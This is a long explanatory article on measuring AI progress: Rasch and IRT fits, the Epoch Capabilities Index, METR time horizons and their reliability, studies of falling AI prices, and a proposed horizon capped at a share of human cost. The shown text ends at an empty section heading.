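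Real results are mostly passes and failures, and they never fit exactly, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole record most likely. A common extension adds a slope, a, for each task:

P(success) = logistic(a × (θ − b))

A task with a steep slope separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. If the slope is zero, weak and strong models do equally well, so the task gives no information about ability.

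Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it changes no prediction. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction. The results therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, and someone has to choose both.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a similar model for whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarises a model's results on many benchmarks as one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind it:

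score(m, b) = logistic(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low slope, because scores on it climb gradually as models improve.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because models tested on several benchmarks link them together, as model B links the tasks in the example. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses different numbers. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when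 Epoch AI changed the numbering.

The links are weakest for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the fit can't distinguish hard from extremely hard, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The fit treats each benchmark score as one data point, however many questions the benchmark has. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 2 and its mathematics score implies a capability of 1. If the two benchmarks have similar slopes, the combined estimate is about 1.5. If the coding benchmark's owner then splits it into two halves of equal difficulty and publishes them separately, two scores imply 2 and one implies 1. This doubles the weight of the coding questions and raises the estimate to about 1.67, although the model and the questions are the same.

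Ho and colleagues suggest fitting results for individual questions, but these aren't published for many benchmarks. A question-level fit also requires choosing weights, because if every task counts equally, a benchmark with a thousand tasks can influence the fit far more than one with 15.

The ECI's unit has no meaning outside the index, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gains with a familiar one, such as the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The index also leaves out speed and price. If one developer spends $1 per question and another spends $100, their scores enter the fit in the same way. Studies of how prices change can still use the index to define a fixed level of capability.

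To give the scale some outside meaning, Ho and colleagues related it to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They fitted the line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and kept the rest to check it. The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The third column below shows the results of applying the formula to their published capabilities.

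| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 min | 109 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The formula's estimates are roughly the right size, but its figure for Claude Opus 4 is half of METR's. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a general index understates how well a model that is especially good at coding will do on them.

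The conversion also magnifies small errors. A difference of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of two in the horizon.

### From difficulty to human time

Ho and colleagues' formula gives a horizon for each model but no human time for any task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate the task times themselves. They fitted the version with slopes to passes and failures on METR's tasks, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, GDPval and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For METR's tasks, which have human times, they then fitted a straight line:

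ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a 30-minute task should take about two and a half hours. The line can be used to estimate the human time for any task in the other benchmarks from its difficulty alone. It also gives a model's 50% horizon, which is the time at the difficulty equal to the model's ability, because the model has an even chance of solving a task of that difficulty.

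Liu and colleagues checked these estimates on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median estimate rose with each band. These estimates matched the bands better than estimates from two language models given the task descriptions. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the time it took the first person or team to solve the challenge.

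The Cybench result is weaker than the 92.3% figure suggests because it seems to rest on very few tasks. 12 out of 13 gives that percentage, and a later corpus that took its Cybench data from BRIDGE contains only 15 tasks. The estimates explained 45% of the variation in human times, and those times come from first solvers, who are likely to be faster than typical professionals. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every challenge that no model solved, because the results don't show how hard a task is if every model fails it. The method therefore can't estimate times for tasks just beyond the ability of current models, where a longer scale would be most useful.

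That later corpus, from *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), combines 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks, covering 11,891 tasks and 745 combinations of model and harness. Krsteski and colleagues repeated BRIDGE's method on 158 tasks with human times and found a slope of 0.80 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.90). Each unit of difficulty therefore multiplies human time by e^0.80, or about 2.2 (about 2.0 to 2.5). They call this a check on their software. Their data overlap with BRIDGE's, so the match shows that others can repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show that the same slope would hold for new tasks.

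BRIDGE's horizons also differ from METR's. BRIDGE puts the best model's horizon at roughly two hours. That model was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original tasks. Two hours is just inside the lower end of METR's interval.

Part of the gap may come from the direction of the fit. BRIDGE predicts time from difficulty, while METR predicts success from time. When the data are scattered, the two directions give different lines. With the scatter in BRIDGE's data, predicting difficulty from time would imply that each unit of difficulty multiplies task time by about 2.7 instead of 2.26. For a model three units above the average METR task, the horizon would then be about 20 times the length of a typical task instead of 12. BRIDGE's estimate of the horizon's doubling time would also fall from about six months to about five.

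A task's estimated difficulty also depends on what counts as a pass. HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks in Messier, has between 23 and 194 checks per task and requires an agent to pass all of them, which only 0.17% of attempts did. If passing half the checks were enough, about 30% of the same attempts would succeed. On a Rasch scale, the stricter rule makes the tasks roughly 5.5 units harder. If each unit multiplies the estimated human time by 2.2, the same legal work would appear to take a human about 80 times as long. This calculation is crude, since it treats all tasks and agents as alike, but it shows why a line fitted to METR's tasks can give misleading time estimates for a benchmark with a different scoring rule.

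Differences in spending cause a similar problem, because none of these fits includes the cost of an attempt. AISI found that a larger token budget can lengthen the same model's horizon. If a corpus pools runs with different budgets, the fit will attribute some of the effect of spending to the models' ability or the tasks' difficulty. For their own ability estimates, Krsteski and colleagues kept the harness with the highest success rate for each model and benchmark, regardless of cost.

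### Do horizons carry over to other kinds of work?

Human time can serve as a common unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. In July 2025, METR tested this in areas outside software: computer use, mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, autonomous driving and simulated robotics (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

METR found that time horizons in other domains follow similar exponential trends but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A model with a two-hour horizon for software may therefore have a horizon of minutes for one job and days for another.

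One example is OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay on why AI had automated so little work, reports that people scored about 73% on it and the best AI systems a little over 40%. People typically need under two minutes per task, so the AI score suggests a horizon of less than two minutes. At the time, the best horizons on METR's software tasks were about an hour.

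Those figures are out of date. GPT-6 Astra completes most OSWorld tasks, so the tasks are now too short to measure its horizon. Given its score on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, its horizon for computer use could well be over an hour, but that score includes partial credit, so it can't establish this.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR found only a weak link between human time and success on questions about videos, and that METR doubted whether a time horizon made sense there. It also cites Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks. In BRIDGE's results, success also fell much less steeply with estimated human time on MLE-bench and GDPval than on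 METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

When a model's success rate depends only weakly on task length, a small change in that rate can shift its estimated time horizon a lot. The table shows the horizons that METR's formula gives for a model that solves 55% or 60% of one-hour tasks, using two values for the slope per doubling of task length.

| Success on one-hour tasks | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.1 |
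|---|---|---|
| 55% | 76 minutes | 4 hours |
| 60% | 96 minutes | 17 hours |

Scoring five percentage points higher lengthens the horizon by about a quarter with the steeper slope, but quadruples it with the shallow one. With the shallow slope, an ordinary sampling error could therefore quadruple the estimated horizon.

A single number may also not be enough to describe a model. Krsteski and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark and looked for patterns shared across the rankings. The strongest shared pattern explained only 25% to 34% of the variation, depending on which benchmarks they included. This probably understates how much the benchmarks have in common, because the researchers filled in the many missing results with an average rank, which hides real agreement. When they sorted the benchmarks into five broad groups, such as programming and office work, the strongest pattern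 explained 55% of the variation.

The overall order of models is more consistent. Krsteski and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to their corpus, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI's, although the two used different mixes of benchmarks. The exact order at the top still depends on the mix. Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it.

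### How reliable are METR's horizons?

The method works best on METR's software tasks, because human time predicts success on them well. Even then, small groups of tasks can have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the best horizons of 2025 fell between one and four hours, but METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take humans one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed all of the about six tasks that take two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

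The essay also points out that METR had published descriptions of its tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs. It warns that a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. One of the original paper's authors replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into horizons.

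The choice of tasks can substantially change the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Horizons since 2023 now appeared to double every 131 days instead of every 165. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

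Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them; the other 26 times were estimates. If those estimates are generally too long, the strongest models' horizons will be too long as well. Even with the extra tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under 3 hours to over 12 hours. METR's warning about values above 16 hours applies where the model fails few of the tasks in the set, which leaves little data to fix the position of the fitted curve.

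Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that could bend, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Growth from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

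Their curve better predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fit. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same results. The correction therefore matters more for the history of the trend than for current models. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take about 30 hours. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal another flat stretch if there were one.

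Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs add less information than they seem to. If runs of the same model on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. An evaluator with money for more runs will usually learn more by adding tasks than by repeating old ones.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own model, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. If they are right about the flat stretch, METR's figures are better read as general ability on these tasks, expressed in minutes, than as exact task lengths.

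### Is the exponential trend built into the method?

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. The essay recovers the trend from each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, without checking which tasks the model solved.

Two commenters on the essay answered part of this. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still got an exponential trend. The other commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length and found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals. The exponential trend therefore doesn't come from the logistic curve.

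The METR employee traced the growth to the tasks instead. Their lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Task lengths from one second to 16 hours span about 16 doublings. If each doubling contains a similar number of tasks, a model that doubles its horizon solves about another sixteenth of all the tasks, or 6 percentage points. Figures in one of the comments match this well. GPT-5 scored 70% on METR's original tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, and Opus's horizon was about twice as long.

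The same results would show slow, steady progress if charted as raw scores, but they show rapid growth when charted as horizons. Horizons are calculated using the time humans take to do the tasks, so any claim that progress is exponential depends on those times and on whether hours are the right unit.

### Are equal steps on the scale equal gains?

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A temperature scale has them, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on it. Exam scores don't, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better in any useful sense.

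Lewis applies this to the ECI through the logistic function. In the Rasch example, going from 27% to 50% was one unit of ability and going from 50% to 88% was two. The logistic function determines those sizes, and Lewis says other functions with different spacing fit benchmark data just as well. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad pattern survives. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives nearly the same picture, with a correlation of about 0.97.

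He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on new benchmarks would still rise quickly, and progress could look steady. The ECI's equation can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which is only approximately true of real benchmarks.

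Both the ECI and METR's horizons show progress speeding up in 2024, but Lewis suggests that a shared flaw in the benchmarks could explain both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a real speed-up. Ho and colleagues are also cautious about their estimate that the rate of improvement almost doubled in the spring of 2024. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

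Time horizons avoid an arbitrary unit, since an hour has a meaning outside the benchmark. Lewis argues that hours of human work don't measure capability in equal steps. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than double the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so equal steps would make it a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which few people believe.

That is a good objection to calling one model twice as capable as another because its horizon is twice as long, but it matters less to someone who wants to know which jobs a model can do. Two hours of an engineer's time cost twice as much as one, whether or not the second hour requires more ability. A buyer can compare the cost of running a model with the cost of the engineer's time, if the human times are accurate and the tasks resemble the buyer's own.

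Ho and colleagues point out that some uses of a capability scale don't depend on what its unit means. Lewis accepts that a better score is usually evidence of a better model, so rankings remain valid even if his argument invalidates the sizes of the gaps. Nguyen and Fithian suggest avoiding the problem by plotting each model's chance of success at several fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. Readers can then see where progress has occurred without assuming that every doubling of the horizon is an equal gain.

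## What have studies of price across many benchmarks found?

None of the scales in the previous section accounts for price. A few studies have combined prices with benchmark results, and most of them estimate how fast the price of reaching a given level of performance falls. Their estimates range from less than twofold to a thousandfold a year.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks at different dates. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME (a school mathematics contest) and SWE-bench Verified. The team used token counts that Epoch AI had published for its own runs, and took prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models and providers. They used the cheapest provider of each model between April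 2024 and November 2025.

They fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

ln(price) = β0 + β1 × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β2 × t

The β1 term accounts for better scores costing more. With t in years, β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price of a given score. On GPQA Diamond, β2 is about −1.67, so the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The table gives the yearly factor for each benchmark, with 90% intervals. A factor below 1 means the price rose. The "best-value" column leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

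| Benchmark | Best-value models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the best-value column as a five- to tenfold fall each year. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents, and its best-value estimate rests on 13 data points. They acknowledge that the interval around this estimate is wide enough to include the possibility of no progress.

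Some of the fall comes from the best-value filter itself, because the lowest price so far can never rise, even if prices go up and down at random. The fall is real for a buyer who always switches to the best offer, but it doesn't describe the price of the typical model on sale.

To estimate how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can host such a model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. The best-value open models became about 4.6 times cheaper a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper a year, and removing that effect leaves a factor of about 3. The team attributes this remainder to algorithms, in which they include better training data and the training of small models on the output of large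 ones. The remainder also depends on counting only the best-value models. With all open models included, it is 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which would mean that algorithms made the same score slightly more expensive.

### The price of a record score

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while the price of a given score falls. If the same score becomes ten times cheaper but a new record needs 50 times as much computation, the new record costs five times as much as the last one. The estimate of the rise is rough, because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks.

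The team also estimated how much progress would remain if spending stayed the same, by fitting the trend in scores with and without the price of the run as a variable. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, holding the price fixed cut the yearly gain roughly in half. A model that scores 50% would reach about 79% a year later when price is left out and 66% when it is held fixed. On the mock AIME, the difference is much smaller, 93% against 90%.

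This is relevant to Ord's argument that higher spending explains some of the growth in time horizons. A good part of the improvement on the science questions came with higher spending, but little of the improvement on contest mathematics did. The method can show only that price and score rose together, and it can't distinguish spending on a larger model from spending on longer reasoning.

### The cheapest way to a correct answer

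In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) include human experts in the comparison. As mentioned earlier, they price each problem at the lowest cost per success of any model or human expert. They call the average over a benchmark's problems the frontier cost-of-pass. They set one expert price per benchmark, using evidence such as annotators' pay, contest rules and tutoring rates, and assume that the expert is nearly always right.

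One study tested ten models on six benchmarks and found that the best choice of model varied widely by benchmark. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME problems, o1 together with an expert cost $2.85 per problem, while the Llama model with an expert cost $15.33, because the expert had to do most of the work.

The 2024 AIME contest has 30 problems, and the published costs fit an expert price of $20 a problem, so each problem that a model can't solve adds about 67 cents to the average cost per problem. The average for OpenAI's o3-mini with an expert is $2.03, which matches the cost of three unsolved problems ($2.00) plus about three cents for the model. If this reading is right, making o3-mini free would lower the average by only about three cents, while solving one more problem would cut it by about a third.

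The yearly declines differ between benchmarks for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 24.5-fold decline on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and a 3.23-fold decline on AIME 2024. The average cost can fall to the price of the tokens once models can solve nearly every problem, but the expert's fee keeps it higher while a few problems remain out of reach. Erol and colleagues say that the cost of complex quantitative tasks roughly halved every few months, which at the quoted rates means every two and a half months on MATH 500 and every seven months on AIME 2024. Their data cover only May 2024 to February 2025, so a yearly rate extends the trend beyond the months they observed.

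They also tested taking a majority vote among several answers and having the model revise its own answers, two common ways of spending more at test time. The accuracy gains rarely justified the cost.

### One price index for the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asks how a statistics agency should measure the price of AI. Agencies usually follow each product over time and average the changes in its price. This method misses most of the change in the price of AI, because companies tend to release a better model at about the old price instead of cutting the price of the old one.

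To correct for quality, Zhu first estimates one capability figure, θ, for each model from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using item response theory much as Epoch AI's index does. Capability then goes into a second equation, fitted to the posted prices of models on sale:

ln(price) = α + β × θ + δ

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for each unit of capability, and δ has a separate value for each month. The change in δ measures the price change at constant capability. Suppose a $10 model is on sale in January, and a model one unit more capable appears in June, also at $10. If β is 0.5, the new model would have cost $10 × e^0.5, or about $16.50, in January. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by 39%, even though neither model's price changed.

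From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 7% a year by the ordinary method and about 40% a year by Zhu's index (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the fall in the index came in two of the 18 months, and the index didn't fall in the last seven months, so the yearly rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

The result also depends on the spacing of the capability scale, which Lewis considered a fairly minor problem for charts of AI progress. Six of the older benchmarks showed signs that models might have trained on their questions. When Zhu removed them, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated price of a given gain in capability roughly halved. In one calculation, the yearly fall in price shrank from about 59% to 32%. In the version Zhu had specified in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Agreement on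 the ranking of models therefore gives little assurance about how much the price of quality has fallen.

### Why the price per task could go either way

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price per token halves but a new model writes three times as many tokens for the same task, the task costs 50% more. Models that reason at length have increased token use, so Zhu also multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used per task on a fixed set of evaluations. The table converts the results into percentages.

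| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Rolling 7-month window | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Rolling 13-month window | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

A rolling window gives no result until it is full, so the longer window starts later and covers different months. Each series has so few months that a handful of releases can turn a rise into a fall, or the reverse. Every interval includes both a rise and a fall.

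The token counts are a bigger problem than the windows. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. If a model's token use had changed since its release, the series would not show it. An earlier version of the paper reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result, and the data don't show which way the price has moved.

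### Why the published rates differ so much

Two Epoch AI studies report the fastest price falls. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues tracked the lowest token price at which a model reached a given score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the price of a score of at least 87% fell from $15 per million tokens in November 2023 to $0.18 in February 2025, about 83-fold in 15 months. Emberson and Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) accounts for the number of tokens used as well as their price. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the study takes the cheapest model at each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and finds an average fall of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

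| Study | What the price buys | Models counted | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | A token, at a fixed score | Cheapest | Falls 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | An answer, at a fixed score | Cheapest | Falls 13-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer | Cheapest for each problem, or an expert | Falls 3- to 25-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | Best-value | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
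| Zhu | A token, at a fixed capability | All with a price and a capability estimate | Falls 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a record score | Record holders | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

Counting tokens instead of whole tasks helps explain why Cottier and colleagues' rates are so high, but not why Zhu's is low, since Zhu also measures price per token. The main difference between those two is probably which models each includes. If an old model stays on sale at $10 and an equally good one appears at $1, the cheapest price falls tenfold, but the geometric mean of the two prices falls only about threefold, to $3.16. If 90% of use then moves to the new model, the geometric mean weighted by use is nearly eightfold below the original price. Zhu could check the effect of weighting only for 56 models in 2025, where it raised the yearly fall from about 7-fold to 21-fold.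 Both figures are far above the main index's rate, so the choice of models and months also matters a great deal.

The cheapest capable model is more relevant for comparing AI with human labour, because someone deciding whether to automate a job can choose it. But a company that has built its product around one model may be slow to switch, in which case its costs will fall more slowly than the lowest price for a capable model.

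Prices also fall faster for newly reached scores than for older ones. Pplware reports that prices fall by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given level and by 32% a quarter two years later, which are yearly factors of about 75 and 5. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A study that follows newly reached scores will therefore find a steeper decline than one that follows old ones. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

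Differences between subjects are smaller but still large in practice. Emberson and Roodman's quarterly rates are equivalent to roughly 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the mock AIME is consistent with the mathematics range, but its interval is wide.

Single examples can show much larger price falls than these averages. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions at 81% accuracy for about $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. But OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July 2026. If the $0.0004 reflects that cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold a day earlier. OpenAI attributes the cut to more efficient operation, but outsiders can't tell how much of a price change comes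 from lower costs and how much from a smaller profit.

All of the rates at a fixed score could be too high if companies train cheap models specifically for well-known tests.

### How much work does a dollar buy?

Of these studies, the one by Gundlach and colleagues comes closest to addressing the question. Its charts show the best score available below a fixed price per benchmark run. On the mock AIME, a ten-cent run scored about as well as a one-dollar run had three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores at low prices levelled off.

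Such a chart shows how many problems a model solves at a given price, but not how long a task it could complete. The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. A model whose score rises from 40% to 80% at the same price can solve twice as many of these short problems, but may still fail at any task that takes a person a day.

Erol and colleagues calculate the human prices in *Cost-of-Pass* from working time and wages, but they use a single time for every problem in a benchmark, so their data can't show whether a model fails on the longer ones. Zhu's capability scale has no unit of time, and its token counts are averages for each model, so they don't give separate costs for easy and hard tasks. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks by how long they take people, but the price study that includes it reports only each model's overall score and the cost of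 the whole run.

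## How could a cost-normalised horizon be built from many benchmarks?

No published study seems to have combined results from several benchmarks into one time horizon at a fixed share of human cost, though a few come close. AISI fits its cyber horizons to success rates within a chosen token limit, but it covers only one kind of work and gives every task the same limit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks but doesn't limit the cost. *When Agents Slow Down* compares agents on four benchmarks at equal budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but reports Elo ratings (used to rank chess players) instead of task lengths.

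An evaluator could build a cost-normalised horizon by combining published methods, but nobody has tested the combination.

### A horizon with a spending cap

Let H(r) be the length of human task that a model completes half the time when it may spend at most a share r of what a human would cost. If a task takes a human t hours at an hourly wage w, the model's limit is:

cap = r × w × t

Redwood's idea is to measure every model's horizon at the same fraction of human cost. This method applies it to benchmarks whose tasks need people paid different wages. The table shows the caps for human work that costs $150 an hour.

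| Human time | Human cost | Cap at r = 1/32 | Cap at r = 1/16 | Cap at r = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $75 | $2.34 | $4.69 | $18.75 |
| 2 hours | $300 | $9.38 | $18.75 | $75 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $37.50 | $75 | $300 |

Suppose a model passes a two-hour task after spending $12, or 4% of the human cost. The attempt counts as a failure at r = 1/32, where the cap is $9.38, and as a success at r = 1/16, where the cap is $18.75.

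The cap also limits the cost per success. On tasks of length H(r), half the attempts succeed and each attempt can cost at most r times the human cost, so the cost per success is at most 2r times the human cost, or one eighth of it when r = 1/16.

H(r) is best reported at several values of r, each double the last. If a model's horizon is 50 minutes at r = 1/32 and 60 minutes at r = 1, extra money makes little difference. If it is 5 minutes at r = 1/32 and 60 minutes at r = 1, the model needs something close to a human's budget to do its longest tasks. A cap tied to wages suits decisions about paid work but not safety thresholds, which depend on what an attacker could spend.

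### From usage logs to capped successes

The evaluator first prices every attempt using one dated price list. Li and colleagues did this from the tokens used per task, and estimate that a full run of their benchmark costs from $285 for the cheapest model to $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. H(r) depends on how much the model had spent when it submitted a passing answer, so the evaluator has to record the running cost at every submission as well as the final total.

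The nominal limit can't replace that record. In *GateTruth* (2026), which audits benchmarks for chip design, the harness checks the budget only between calls, so one long call can push spending over the limit. If a run with an $18.75 limit passes the two-hour task after spending $20, the attempt counts as a success at r = 1/8 but not at r = 1/16.

Price changes have a simple effect on the result. If a provider halves all of a model's prices, every attempt costs half as much, so:

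new H(r) = old H(2r)

The evaluator can update the whole curve this way without rerunning anything, if tokens account for the whole cost and the original runs were long enough. Doubling the assumed human wage has the same effect as halving the model's prices, so readers can also substitute their own wage assumptions.

Human times are harder to correct. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long office tasks, has at least two junior workers do each task without AI. A third joins if their times differ substantially, and the benchmark records the average of the two shortest times. If three people took 40, 60 and 120 minutes, this method would give 50 minutes, while METR's geometric mean would give 66. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* also estimates a market price for each task, which could replace t × w in the cap.

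According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the times in METR's enlarged task set are expert estimates. An error in these times affects the result twice, since it changes both the length of the task and the money the model may spend. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, then:

reported H(r) = 2 × correct H(2r)

If a model's correct horizon is 60 minutes at r = 1/16 and 75 minutes at r = 1/8, its reported horizon at r = 1/16 would therefore be 150 minutes.

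BRIDGE's method could estimate missing human times from how hard the tasks are for models. But those estimates can't help test whether human time predicts a model's success, because they already depend on which tasks models solve.

### Can an evaluator apply the cap afterwards?

Running every task at each value of r would be expensive. *CheckerBench* (2026), which asks agents to write programs that find flaws in code, avoids a similar expense by applying time limits to finished runs, counting only the work completed by 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes. The same method works for dollar limits, but an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

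Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 136 small bug-fixing tasks with four runs per task in each condition. They varied whether the harness enforced a 1,532-token limit and what they told the agent about it in the prompt.

| Limit enforced? | Added to the prompt | Runs that fixed the bug | Tokens per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
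| No | Nothing | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | The limit | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | Nothing | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | An unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | The limit | 57.9% | 1,053 |

A model can't react to a limit that isn't stated, so the silent limit should give about the same result as a limit applied afterwards. Stating the limit raised the success rate from 53.5% to 57.9%, but adding an unrelated sentence raised it slightly more, so the information about the limit gave no measurable advantage.

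That is encouraging for limits applied after a run, but the experiment was far from typical agent work. It used two small open models, and the limit allowed only a few short attempts at a fix. A stronger model with a $75 budget has many more ways to plan its spending, so rerunning some tasks with caps announced in advance is still worthwhile.

### Attempts that stopped too early

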